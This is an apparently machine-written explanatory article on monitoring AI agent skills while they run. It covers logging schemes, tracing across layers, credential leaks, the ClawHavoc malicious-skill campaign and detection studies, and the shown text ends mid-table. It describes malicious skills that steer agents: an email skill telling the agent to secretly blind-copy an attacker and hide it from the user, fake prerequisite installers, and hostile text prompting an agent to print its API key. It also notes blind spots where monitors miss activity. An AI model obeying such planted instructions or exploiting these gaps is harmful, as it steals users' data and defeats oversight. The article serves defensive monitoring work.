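# Monitoring AI agent skills while they run: logs, suspicious behaviour and time limits

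## What happens when an agent runs a skill

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by acting on a computer, for example by reading and writing files, running commands and sending requests over the network. An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads when a task calls for it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and published it as an open standard in December 2025. Other agents now load the same folders, including OpenClaw, a free program that people run on their own machines and direct through messaging apps. Anyone can write a skill, and many users install skills from strangers through public registries. Malicious skills have already appeared in these registries. Monitoring a skill means observing the agent while it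 uses the skill and judging whether its actions match what the user asked for.

### What a skill contains

The Agent Skills *Specification* defines a skill as a folder that contains at least a SKILL.md file. This file opens with metadata, which must include a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. Instructions follow, in any format. The folder can also hold scripts for the agent to run, reference documents for it to read, and assets such as templates. In Anthropic's example, a skill for PDF files, SKILL.md contains the main instructions, a second file covers forms, and a Python script extracts the form fields from a document.

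Very little in the skill's folder limits what the skill can do. An optional compatibility field can mention that a skill needs network access, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ignores it. According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, *Extend Claude with skills*, the `allowed-tools` field lets the agent use the listed tools without asking the user for approval. Despite the field's name, every other tool stays available under the user's ordinary permission settings. A separate field does remove tools, but the skill's author decides whether to include it.

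### How an agent finds and loads it

A language model only produces text, so the program around it, called the harness, carries out actions. The harness sends the model the conversation so far, which is the model's context. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call, which is a request to do something such as run a command or read a file. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the context and sends the updated context back to the model. This loop repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

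Skills enter the context in stages to save space. When a session starts, the harness scans certain directories (usually one in the project and one in the user's home folder) for subfolders with a SKILL.md. It gives the model only each skill's name and description, which take up roughly 50 to 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of one). The full SKILL.md is added when the skill seems relevant, and the supporting files only when the work requires them. According to the implementation guide from Agent Skills, the model in most harnesses decides which SKILL.md to load by reading the list of descriptions, without a keyword rule.

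Loading a skill can leave different log records depending on how it happens. Some harnesses let the model open SKILL.md with its normal file-reading tool, so the event looks like any other file read. Others provide a dedicated tool for loading skills, which produces a clearly labelled event. If the user types the skill's name as a command, the harness inserts the skill's text and the model makes no tool call.

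In Claude Code, a SKILL.md file can contain shell commands that the harness runs before the model receives the text, replacing each command with its output. This can insert the current state of a project into the instructions. Because the commands run without any request from the model, a monitor that checks only the model's tool calls would miss them. An administrator can switch the feature off for skills that users, projects or plugins supply.

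### Why it acts with the user's authority

A skill has no account or password of its own. Unless someone has set up a sandbox (an isolated environment without access to real data or services), the agent runs under the user's login, so a command the model issues because of a line in SKILL.md reaches the same files as a command the user typed. Gao, Liu and He (2026) warn in *RUNTIMETICKETS* that the agent can become a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program with legitimate authority that an outsider steers into misusing that authority.

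OpenClaw's *Skills* documentation describes how the harness places the API keys configured for a skill into its own process for the duration of a run. Programs started by that process normally inherit the keys, but the keys do not pass into a sandbox this way. The documentation also advises users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them. This is sensible, but reading the files cannot show what a skill will do with a particular task and particular data.

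### One harmless run, step by step

Gao and colleagues give the example of a skill for writing a report and emailing it to whoever is named in the user's task. The file names and details below are invented, but the order of events is typical.

1. **Request.** The user asks the agent to draft the monthly sales report and mail it to Dana in accounts. The model receives this sentence together with the list of installed skills.
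2. **Loading of SKILL.md.** One description matches the task. The model asks to read that skill's SKILL.md, and the harness returns the text: summarise the figures, save the result as `report.pdf`, then run `send_report.py` with the file and the recipient's address.
3. **Model step.** The model reads the sales figures through another tool call, writes the report and has the harness save it.
4. **Tool call.** The model asks the harness to run `python scripts/send_report.py report.pdf`, followed by Dana's address. Depending on the settings, the harness asks the user for approval or goes ahead.
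5. **Helper script.** The operating system starts a Python process. The script opens the report, fetches the mail password from the user's configuration and assembles a message.
6. **Send.** The script connects to the mail server and hands over the message. This is the outbound send, the moment at which data leaves the machine.
7. **Result.** The script prints "sent" and exits. The harness passes that word to the model, which tells the user that the report is on its way.

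The model never needed to read the code in step 5. Claude Code's documentation describes such a script as "executed, not loaded", which means the harness runs it and only its output enters the context.

Gao and colleagues pair this skill with a malicious version that keeps every step and adds one, which emails the workspace's credential file to the same recipient. The user has approved that address, so only the attachment reveals the attack. To detect it, a monitor must be placed where it can inspect what the email contains.

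### Four places to observe the run

**The model's context** contains the user's request, the text of SKILL.md, the command that the model chose and the word "sent". It is the only observation point that shows the request and the instructions together, and a monitor needs both to check whether an action fits the task. But the context holds only what the harness puts there. If the helper script mails two files and prints "sent" once, the context looks the same as in the harmless run. The text is also harder to read from outside the agent, because traffic to the model's provider is encrypted. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reads the data inside the agent's process, just before encryption and just after decryption.

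**The tool call** is a structured record of a tool's name and arguments. It exists before the action happens, so a monitor placed here can refuse the action. However, the call doesn't always show what the action will do. When the agent runs the helper script, the call contains only the command `python scripts/send_report.py report.pdf` and an address, and it is the same whether the script mails one file or two. A monitor could read the script first, but predicting what the script will send is harder than observing it, especially if the script downloads more code or behaves differently from one day to the next.

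**The operating system** shows what the script actually does: the new process, each file it opens, and each connection it makes. In the malicious run, it would show the script opening the credential file, but not why. Zheng and colleagues point out that at this level an agent writing a script for data analysis looks the same as a compromised agent writing a malicious one. The number of events is also a problem, because a single build or test command can start many processes and touch a great many files, nearly all of them irrelevant.

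**The network** shows data leaving the machine, whether the agent or a script sent it, as long as all traffic has to pass through the monitored point. Gao and colleagues force it through a proxy, an intermediary for outgoing connections, that reads who receives the data, what is sent and how much. A proxy that cannot decrypt the traffic often sees only the destination server and the number of bytes. For the emailed report, it would see the mail provider's server but not Dana's address, which is inside the encrypted message. Even a proxy that reads everything has no record of the instructions that led to the data being sent, and it misses harm that stays on the machine, such as deleted files or loosened permissions.

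Combining these views helps, but joining the records is difficult. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that installs a scheduled job, which connects to an attacker an hour later. Tools that log prompts and tool calls record the installation but miss the connection, while tools that monitor the system record the connection but cannot link it to the model exchange that caused it. AgentSight (Zheng and colleagues) uses both sources, but it follows only the agent's own process and its descendants. It therefore does not follow the job, which is started by the system's scheduler.

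### Why a skill is harder to observe than an ordinary tool

An ordinary tool runs when the model calls it, and an investigator can match the arguments to the result. A skill's scripts can work the same way, but its text also changes what the model does next. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects into a "context plane", where a skill alters the model's reasoning before any tool call, and an "action plane", where tool calls, file access and network traffic take place. A monitor on the action plane records the consequences of the text but not its influence on the model's reasoning.

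A skill's influence can also outlast the task it was loaded for. In Claude Code, the text of a loaded skill stays in the conversation for the rest of the session, although any tool approvals it brought end when the user sends their next message. Suppose the user of the report skill asks an hour later for help with a spreadsheet, and the agent mails the spreadsheet to Dana. The model might have misread the request, or it might have been following a line in SKILL.md ("always share finished work with the recipient"), a second skill, or something in the spreadsheet, all of which were in the context when it acted.

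Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, an article on a white paper from the security vendor Noma, reports that defenders can log when a skill loads and what the agent does next, but can only guess which instruction caused the action. It contrasts this with tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside services, where each call leaves a structured record. The contrast is fair for a single run but slightly overstated, because MCP tools can also return text that steers a model, and a skill's SKILL.md is a file that someone can keep and compare. Defenders who have time can also run the same request repeatedly with the skill on and off, a comparison that Anthropic recommends for checking whether a skill works. If the unwanted mail appears only when the skill is on, the skill is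 very probably involved. The comparison doesn't show which line was responsible, and its result comes too late for a check that must approve or block the mail before it is sent.

### Measuring a monitor, and limiting a run

Three measures describe how well a monitor separates malicious skills or runs from harmless ones. The detection rate is the share of malicious ones that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags. Precision is the share of everything flagged that was malicious or unauthorised. Gao and colleagues instead count errors, which they call "overlook" (a malicious skill gets through) and "overkill" (the defence blocks a harmless one).

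Precision depends heavily on how common malicious skills are, so it is easy to misread. In an invented registry with 10 malicious skills and 1,000 harmless ones, a monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% would flag 9 malicious skills and 50 harmless ones. Its precision would be 9/59, or about 15%, so most of its alarms would be false. On a test set with 1,000 of each, the same monitor would flag 900 malicious skills and 50 harmless ones, for a precision of about 95%.

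A time limit can apply to a single call or to the whole run. A per-call limit caps how long the harness waits for one action, such as the command that runs `send_report.py`. When it expires, the harness typically reports an error to the model, which can try again or find another way. A whole-run limit caps the total time from the request to the final answer. When it expires, the work stops, perhaps with the report written but not yet mailed, and the model gets no chance to recover. Neither limit replaces the other. For example, twenty calls of 50 seconds each would all pass a one-minute per-call limit but together take almost 17 minutes.

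## What to record: the log of one skill run

A log of a skill run is a time-ordered list of events that lets someone work out later what happened. Investigators usually need to know which skill the agent loaded, who asked for the task, what the scripts did and where any data went. Two existing schemes record part of this, but neither records enough to reconstruct the report-mailing run. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for recording what software does and has been adding names for the actions of AI agents. Claude Code exports its own set of events in OpenTelemetry's format.

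### OpenTelemetry's names for agent events

OpenTelemetry's basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a list of fields. A span can point to another span as its parent, and the spans that descend from one starting operation form a trace. This structure is well established, but the names for AI operations are newer. The project calls such agreed names semantic conventions. For example, `gen_ai.request.model` is the field for the model that receives a request.

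OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists eight operations, including a chat request to a model, the invocation of an agent and the execution of a tool. When an agent starts work, the conventions always require the operation's name and the model's provider. If the information exists, they also require other fields, including the agent's name and version, a conversation identifier and the type of any error. They recommend token counts but don't require them. The text that the model receives is "opt-in", so it is logged only if someone enables it.

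None of the eight operations is for loading a skill, and the conventions have a version field for agents but not for skills. A developer can log a skill being loaded as an ordinary tool execution or invent a field for it, which other companies' software won't recognise. Vendors that build on the conventions have the same gap. Honeycomb, which sells tools for analysing such data, has no entry for skills in its list of operations. Sentry's *Gen_ai Attributes* lists skill loading under "other", in a field that Sentry added and marks as not part of OpenTelemetry.

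The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to the AI names in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including names for MCP in 1.39. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved the AI names into a separate repository in June 2026, with version 1.42.0 of the main conventions. On 21 August that repository had no official release, and the names still had the status "Development". A team that adopts the names now should record which version it used, because a search written for one version can miss events logged under another.

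### What Claude Code exports

Claude Code sends nothing to an organisation's own log store until someone configures the export. It can then send metrics (running totals such as tokens and cost), events, and traces, which are in beta and must be enabled separately. Agents built with Anthropic's Agent SDK produce the same data because, according to Anthropic, the SDK runs Claude Code as a child process and has no telemetry of its own.

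The most useful events for a skill run are `user_prompt`, `skill_activated`, `api_request` (a call to the model), `tool_decision` (an approval or refusal) and `tool_result`. By default, a prompt event contains the length of the prompt but not its text, and a tool result contains the tool's name, the duration, whether the call succeeded, and the size of the input and output, but not the command. The setting `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1` adds commands, file paths and other arguments. Other settings add the prompts, the model's replies, tool output (in traces only) and the full text of each exchange with the model.

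Claude Code can record a skill's name, but by default it hides many of the names an investigator would want. The `skill_activated` event lists user-defined skills and skills from third-party plugins only as `custom_skill`. The `api_request` event lists user-defined skills by name but those from third-party plugins as `third-party`. The setting for tool details restores the real names in both events.

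Anthropic lists no field for a skill's version or for a fingerprint of its files. If the skill came with a plugin, the `plugin_loaded` event can include the plugin's version, but only if the plugin declares one and its name isn't hidden. Claude Code computes the event's `plugin_id_hash` field from the plugin's name and marketplace, so the hash stays the same when the plugin's code changes and can't serve as a fingerprint of that code.

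A project's settings files cannot turn the export on or redirect it, but they can turn off the events or another signal by setting its exporter to `none`, which is a risk with untrusted projects. Administrators can prevent this by fixing the exporter in their centrally managed settings.

### A sample log of the report run

The log below records the harmless run from the previous section, using invented values. It combines events from the harness, the operating system and a network proxy that can read outgoing mail. The table omits the run identifier, `r-58`, which every event shares. The "parent" column gives the number of the event that led to each one.

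| No. | Parent | Time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 09:00:00 | Harness | Request typed by user `u-17`, 71 characters, text kept in a separate store |
| 2 | 1 | 09:00:03 | Harness | Model call: 4,100 tokens in, 60 out |
| 3 | 2 | 09:00:03 | Harness | Skill loaded: `monthly-report`, declared version 1.2, content hash `9c1e…`, chosen by the model |
| 4 | 1 | 09:00:06 | Harness | Model call: 4,900 tokens in, 80 out, one retry |
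| 5 | 4 | 09:00:06 | Harness | File read: `sales.csv`, 48 KB, allowed by a standing rule |
| 6 | 1 | 09:00:21 | Harness | Model call: 19,000 tokens in, 1,900 out |
| 7 | 6 | 09:00:21 | Harness | File written: `report.pdf`, 212 KB, hash `51b0…`, allowed by a standing rule |
| 8 | 1 | 09:00:24 | Harness | Model call: 21,000 tokens in, 90 out |
| 9 | 8 | 09:00:24 | Harness | Tool call: `python scripts/send_report.py report.pdf` and Dana's address |
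| 10 | 9 | 09:00:31 | Harness | Approval: user accepted this call once |
| 11 | 9 | 09:00:31 | Operating system | Process 4182 started: `python`, script hash `e07d…` |
| 12 | 11 | 09:00:31 | Operating system | Files opened: `report.pdf`, `mail.conf` |
| 13 | 11 | 09:00:32 | Proxy | Send: mail server, Dana's address, one attachment with hash `51b0…`, 291 KB |
| 14 | 11 | 09:00:33 | Operating system | Process 4182 ended: exit status 0, no child processes |
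| 15 | 9 | 09:00:33 | Harness | Tool result: success after 2 seconds, output of 4 characters |
| 16 | 1 | 09:00:35 | Harness | Model call: 21,150 tokens in, 40 out |
| 17 | 1 | 09:00:35 | Harness | Run ended: final answer given, 35 seconds, 70,150 tokens in, 2,170 out |

Event 12 lists only the files outside the Python installation. A real operating-system log would list many more, such as the Python libraries that the script loads.

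### What each field is for

**Which skill was it?** A content hash identifies a skill more reliably than its name or declared version. Attackers can reuse the same code under many names. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, found one malicious payload in 330 files across 70 repositories, under 15 skill names. An author can also change a skill's files without changing the version number. A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from the files themselves, so changing a single character produces a different hash. If a registry later removes a malicious skill, an organisation can search its logs for the hash and find out who ran exactly those files.

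The hash should cover the scripts as well as SKILL.md. Hashing each file separately is better, because otherwise a copy with an edited description would look like a new skill. But a script that downloads code when it runs keeps the same hash whatever it downloads. In Claude Code, an administrator could add the missing hash with a hook, a command that the harness runs at set points such as before a tool call. A hook that runs before tool calls would miss a skill that the user starts by typing its name, because that involves no tool call, so it makes sense to hash every installed skill at the start of the session too.

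**Who asked for it?** Event 1 identifies the user and shows that a person typed the request. Whether a person typed it needs its own field, because Claude Code also logs a `user_prompt` event for turns it starts itself. When Claude Code connects with a plain API key, its events identify the installation and the session but not the user, so the organisation has to add the person's name through its own settings.

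The parent field lets an investigator trace each action back to what led to it. For example, the email in event 13 came from process 4182, which came from the tool call in event 9, which came from the model's reply in event 8. The chain ends at the user's request. It narrows the search for a cause to what the model had in its context at event 8, but it doesn't prove that the skill's text caused the model to make the call.

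The operating system's events record what the script did, while the tool call in event 9 contains only the command. Claude Code would export that command with tool details on, but Anthropic lists no event for the files a script opens or the processes it starts. In the malicious version of the run, the credential file would appear in event 12 but in none of the harness's events.

**Where did the data go, and how much was sent?** The destination shows whether the script used an unexpected server or recipient. The size can reveal a large theft but may miss a small one. Email encodes attachments as text, which makes them about a third larger, so the 212 KB report becomes a message of 291 KB. A 1 KB credential file would add less than 2 KB, which nobody would notice. The number of attachments and their hashes would reveal the extra file, if the proxy can read the message.

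**Who allowed it?** A log needs refusals as well as approvals, since a blocked attempt to read a password file may be the first sign of an attack. Claude Code records a `tool_result` event only for calls that ran, so refusals appear only in `tool_decision` events. These also show whether the decision came from the user, a hook or the configuration. The value `config` covers several possibilities, including a project rule, a company policy and an earlier approval for the whole session, and the event doesn't record which one applied. It can also mean that the permission request failed. An investigator who wants to know who approved a send will therefore need a copy of the permission rules in force at the time.

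**How did it go, and why did it stop?** Exit status, duration, token count and retries help distinguish attacks from ordinary faults. An unusually long run might be a stuck script, a slow model or a long series of retries. If a model call fails twice and then succeeds, Claude Code's events omit the two failures. Traces record each attempt, so the retry in event 4 would appear only with tracing on.

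The log should have a separate field for why the run stopped. A run can end because the agent finished, the user interrupted it, the model refused, the retries ran out or a time limit expired. Anthropic lists events for refusals and exhausted retries but no general event for the end of a run. In traces, the span for the whole interaction ends with the status `UNSET` whatever happened. Without event 17, an investigator has to guess how the run ended from the last event that arrived, and a run that stopped halfway can look like a run whose remaining events got lost.

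### Joining events across layers

The sample log is easy to follow because someone has already joined three sources, each with its own identifiers. The harness records the prompt and the tool call, the operating system records process numbers, and the proxy records network connections. A shared run identifier connects them only if each layer receives it or there is some other way to look it up.

For the first layer, Claude Code puts a `prompt.id` on each event, and this value stays the same until the user's next prompt. Tracing can help with the second layer. When it is on, the harness gives each shell command a `TRACEPARENT` environment variable, which contains the identifiers of the trace and the current tool call. Environment variables are named values that a process normally passes on to the processes it starts. If `send_report.py` reads `TRACEPARENT`, it can attach its own spans to the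 same trace.

A malicious script has no reason to do that. But a monitor in the operating system could read the variable when the process starts, before the script has a chance to change it, and save it next to the process number. The network is the last step. Each outgoing connection has a local port number, which both the operating system and a proxy on the same machine can see. For the report run, the chain would be:

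1. The harness records tool call 9 under run `r-58` and passes the identifier to the command.
2. The operating system records that process 4182 started with that identifier.
3. It also records that process 4182 opened a connection from local port 51514.
4. The proxy records that the connection from port 51514 carried 291 KB to the mail server.

Process numbers and ports get reused, so each match also needs a time. The variable can also be missing. Claude Code leaves it out by default if the organisation sends its model traffic through a custom proxy address, and these are the organisations most likely to be watching their agents' traffic. An administrator then has to set `CLAUDE_CODE_PROPAGATE_TRACEPARENT=1` to include it.

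Without a shared identifier, an investigator can only match events by time, which works on a quiet machine but can fail when several agents run at once. If two agents each start a Python script at 09:00:31 and one script sends data a second later, the investigator would know that data left the machine but not which skill sent it, which user asked for it or which approval covered it. Small differences between clocks make matching harder. The scheduled job from the AgentLoupe example inherits no identifier, so the log has to show that the run created the job.

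Logging is simpler when the run doesn't need the user's real machine. Chen and colleagues ran each skill in its own container and recorded its network traffic, system calls, file activity and printed output. Every event in the container belongs to the skill under test, so there is much less log data to join.

### Volume, sampling and retention

Detailed logs grow quickly. Greptime reports that recording each chat message as a separate event once flooded the records of long conversations and made them hard to search. Logging the full text of every model call takes even more space, because each call sends the whole conversation again. If every call adds *k* tokens to the context, a log of *n* complete requests contains about *kn*²/2 tokens. With 100 calls that add 1,000 tokens each, the conversation ends at 100,000 tokens but the log holds about 5 million. Claude Code cuts each logged request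 at 60 KB by default, which limits the log's size but loses the rest of any longer request. It can write complete requests to files instead.

Sampling, which means keeping only some runs, is a common way to save space. It works well for performance measurements, where a tenth of the runs gives a good estimate of the average, but poorly for security. If a skill steals a password once, on its first run, and the log keeps one run in ten, there is a 90% chance that the log has no record of the theft. A better compromise is to keep a few small events from every run (skill loads, approvals and refusals, process starts, sends and the ending) and store less of the bulky text.

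The same division works for retention. Claude Code deletes its local session transcripts after 30 days by default, while exported events last as long as the organisation's log store keeps them. A malicious skill may go unnoticed for more than a month, so the hashes and destinations should be kept longer than the prompts. A skill can often edit files in the user's home folder, including any log stored there. Sending events to another machine straight away protects those already sent, and tamper-evident records can expose later changes.

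Prompts and tool output can contain customer data, private messages or anything else the user shows the agent, so both schemes leave them out by default. An organisation that needs the text can keep it in a separate store with fewer readers, as in event 1, and let most analysts work from the outline. Reviewing whole sessions with a model requires more of the text, which increases the privacy risk.

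### Secrets copied into logs

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence of how secrets end up in an agent's records. They sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills listed in February 2026 on SkillsMP, a public marketplace. They first searched the sample for signs of credentials, such as the prefixes of well-known API keys, and checked whether the instructions or code handled them unsafely. This left 3,156 candidates.

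The researchers then ran each candidate with Claude Code in a container, using fake credentials that contained a marker unique to the skill so they could recognise them wherever they turned up. Every skill ran three times on a normal task and three times on a task that included hostile text in the material the agent read, such as a web page telling it to print its API key. A skill went on to manual review if it showed signs of a leak in at least two normal runs or at least one hostile run. Three reviewers examined the 1,427 skills that met this test and confirmed leaks in 520, or 3.1% of the full sample. They attributed the leaks to carelessness in 437 skills and malice in 83.

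Debug output was the largest cause of these leaks. Developers often print a value such as an access token to test their code and forget to remove the line. In an ordinary program the token appears on the developer's own screen, but in a skill it enters the model's context, where hostile text can prompt the model to repeat it. The researchers found 1,007 such issues in 352 skills. One skill for Google Workspace printed both tokens that gave access to the user's account.

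The study reports that debug output accounts for 73.5% of the 1,371 issues that came from carelessness. Its share of all 1,708 issues, including those in malicious skills, is 59%. The paper also states that 466 of the 520 skills leaked credentials while running normally. Yet by its own counts, 237 of the 520 leaked in at most one of the three normal runs and qualified only because of the hostile text. The claim is true only if "normally" includes tasks in which the agent reads something an attacker wrote, which happens in some runs but not all.

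The total of 520 is probably too low for the marketplace, because the code analysis couldn't follow a secret from one variable to another and each test run could last at most 120 seconds. Other marketplaces may have different rates.

A log meant to detect credential theft can itself expose credentials, because it can copy secrets that a skill leaks. Suppose that `send_report.py` printed the mail password along with "sent". If Claude Code is set to log tool output, the password goes into the trace. If it logs full requests, it stores the password again with every later model call, as long as the password remains in the conversation. Passwords can also reach the log through command lines. Chen and colleagues found 110 issues in 77 skills that passed credentials in insecure ways such as command arguments, and with tool details on, Claude Code exports the full command, including any password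 in it.

Chen and colleagues recommend that harnesses remove recognisable credentials from a script's output before the model receives it. Doing this before the log is exported would protect the log too. Pattern matching can find keys with a known prefix but not ordinary passwords. A harness that holds the configured keys can search for their exact values, although a script could evade the search by encoding a key. If investigators need to know whether the same secret appears in two events, the log can store a hash made with a private key in place of the secret. A plain hash is weaker because an attacker can hash likely passwords and compare the results.

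### When the law requires a log

The EU's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems for uses the Act lists, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and safety components in regulated products such as machinery. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. For most of these systems, the Act doesn't specify which fields to log. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations using the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. By default, Claude Code keeps local transcripts for only 30 days.

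An agent that mails a sales report would not normally be high-risk, but one with a skill for ranking job applicants probably would be. In 2026, the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

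## What malicious skills did on ClawHub, and which patterns that makes suspicious

In late January 2026, attackers began uploading malware disguised as useful tools to ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw skills. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, and the registry did almost no security review. The campaign, known as ClawHavoc, is well documented. It and two studies that ran malicious skills in containers show roughly which event sequences are suspicious and how often harmless skills produce nearly the same ones.

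### The ClawHavoc campaign

Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, had his OpenClaw agent audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and checked every finding himself. Koi's *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports 341 malicious skills, 335 of which used nearly identical tactics. Koi named that group ClawHavoc. A second first-hand report, OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026), counted 386 malicious skills. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*, the researcher Paul McCarty wrote the report, published it on 1 February and updated it on the next two days. *ClawHavoc* (2026), by Antiy CERT, the response team of a Chinese security company, dates the first malicious upload to 27 January and the mass release to 31 January.

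The attack needed no software flaw. A typical case went as follows:

1. The user installed a skill that promised something popular, such as summaries of YouTube videos or a tracker for cryptocurrency wallets. Another 29 skills had names close to "clawhub", to catch typing errors.
2. SKILL.md contained plausible documentation, often 500 to 700 lines of it, with a section on prerequisites. This section claimed that the skill needed a helper program.
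3. On Windows, the helper was a password-protected archive with the password printed beside the link. The password kept antivirus scanners from looking inside. On macOS, it was a command to paste into the terminal, which fetched a script from the attackers' server, and the script fetched the real program.
4. The program collected passwords and files and sent them to the attackers.

Koi and Antiy CERT identify the macOS program as Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals rent by the month, while McCarty thought his sample was a new strain of another stealer. The reports largely agree that the malware took saved browser passwords, the system's password store, SSH keys (which give access to other machines), cryptocurrency wallets and personal files. Antiy CERT adds that the program showed a fake dialog asking for the system password, then compressed the stolen data before sending it.

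Six of the 341 malicious skills Koi found worked differently from the main group. Two were working search tools for a prediction market, but a line deep in their code gave the attacker an interactive shell on the user's machine whenever the user ran a search. One was a weather tool that read OpenClaw's configuration file, where users keep their API keys, and posted the contents to a public web service. The other three required a fake login tool. Koi lists those three as a separate campaign, although they fetched their malware from the same server as the main group.

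The logs would differ depending on who carried out step 3. If the agent ran the command, the harness recorded a tool call, and the operating system recorded a download and a new process under the agent's. If the user pasted the command into a terminal, the harness recorded only that the skill had loaded. The malware then ran outside the agent's process tree, so a monitor that follows only the agent would have missed the theft.

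By 5 February, ClawHub's operators had removed most of the skills, but Antiy CERT found 60 from one account still available, with 14,285 downloads in total. The number of victims remains unclear, because a download led to an infection only if someone also installed the fake helper.

### Why the counts differ

Published counts of malicious skills on ClawHub in its first weeks range from 49 to 1,184, partly because they were made at different times. Koi repeated its scan as the registry grew, and on 16 February it reported 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. That was more than double its earlier count, but the share had fallen from 12% to under 8%.

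Antiy CERT's total of at least 1,184 malicious skills is eleven days older than Koi's second count but higher, because it covers the registry's whole historical repository, including skills the operators had already removed. All of these skills came from just 12 accounts, and two of those accounts uploaded 90% of them.

Researchers also disagree about whether copies count. McCarty found 28 versions of one "auto-updater" skill that differed mainly in a random suffix. A registry operator has to count each version because someone could install it, but for a developer of a monitor the 28 amount to one example. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) removed duplicates from a collection of 703 malicious skills found on ClawHub and had 193 left. They checked these by hand and confirmed 148 of them as malicious.

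The figures also differ because the methods differ. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 ClawHub skills against a general list of risks in language-model applications, found 49 that were likely malicious, or about 2%. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, cites the security company Bitdefender's figure of about 17% of the skills it analysed. VirusTotal (2026), which runs many antivirus engines on submitted files, reported "hundreds" of malicious skills in early February. Koi's and Antiy CERT's figures are suited to estimating how much malware reached the registry. None of the figures is an estimate of the chance that a skill is malicious today, because that depends on what the operators have since removed and what attackers have since uploaded.

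### Confirming malice by running the skill

ClawHavoc's instructions were easy to recognise as malicious once someone read them. Other malicious skills are harder to tell from careless ones, so two research groups ran skills to find out which were malicious.

For their USENIX Security paper *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two other registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They searched the text and code for 14 patterns, such as reading API keys or hiding instructions in comments, and used a language model to judge the free text, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in its own container, three to five times with different inputs and for at most 60 seconds, and recorded network traffic, system calls and file access. The containers held fake credentials, so finding any of them in outgoing traffic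 proved that the skill had stolen them.

When run, 762 skills showed at least one warning sign: a stolen fake credential, a connection to an undocumented server, hidden code that unpacked itself, or an unexpected attempt to gain administrator rights. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools whose work involves sensitive operations, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences. Even after a first filter had removed 96% of the skills, only about one in five of those with a warning sign was malicious.

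Of the 157 malicious skills, 118 downloaded and ran code from elsewhere, 107 targeted credentials and 90 sent data out. One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157, all imitating well-known brands from a single template. Much of the malicious content was written in plain language. An email skill instructed the agent to blind-copy messages to the attacker and not tell the user. Another skill copied a legitimate presentation skill almost exactly, but added three lines that made the agent run a "backup script", which uploaded the user's files.

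The total of 157 could both miss malicious skills and include harmless ones. The researchers re-examined 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed, which would add about 80 skills if the sample is typical. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired within 60 seconds, and the paper doesn't establish how many of those were malicious. Yang and colleagues relabelled the same 157 by intent and harm, and confirmed only 95 as malicious. They judged 34 harmless and excluded the remaining 28 as risky or ambiguous. Liu and colleagues point out that the registries removed all 157 after being told of them, but this is weak evidence of malice, because removing a reported skill takes a registry little effort.

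Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) needed many examples of every kind of attack to test detectors for *MalSkillBench*, but real collections contain mostly one kind. Of their 703 skills from ClawHub, 86.3% used a fake prerequisite. They therefore had a language model write malicious skills, each with a list of the evidence that a successful attack should leave, such as a particular server, file or command. They then gave a coding agent in a container an ordinary request that matched the skill's advertised purpose, and recorded the system calls of the agent and every process below it for up to 360 seconds.

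A sample passed if at least one listed item appeared in the record, or if a second model judged with a confidence of at least 0.7 that the intended behaviour had occurred. Failed samples went back for rewriting, up to three times. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. The pass rate was 94.5% for attacks in code but 75.8% for attacks written as instructions to the model, which work only if the model follows them.

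For instruction attacks, "verified" also has a weaker meaning. Guo and colleagues counted a sample as verified if the agent noticed the attack and refused, because the skill clearly contained something malicious. That is reasonable for testing a scanner that reads skills, but less suitable for testing a monitor that watches runs, since a refused attack may leave no harmful event to find. In their test, they also knew in advance which server or file to look for, an advantage no monitor has.

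### Five kinds of harm and their look-alikes

A monitor needs descriptions of malicious behaviour that don't depend on a particular server or file name. Gao and colleagues sorted the malicious behaviours in earlier datasets, including the one from Liu and colleagues, into five categories by their effect on the user's system. For each category, the table gives a sequence of logged events and a harmless skill whose log would look much the same. Both are illustrative examples.

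| Harm | Suspicious sequence | Harmless look-alike | What tells them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent out | Opens credential or personal files, packs them together, connects to a new server, sends a similar amount of data | Backup tool | The user asked for a backup and chose the server |
| Destructive change | Lists a folder, then deletes or overwrites files that the run did not create | Clean-up script for a software project | The project can rebuild the deleted files |
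| Weakened access | Adds a login key or loosens permissions, then starts a service or scheduled job | Deployment script | The key belongs to the organisation, and the task named that machine |
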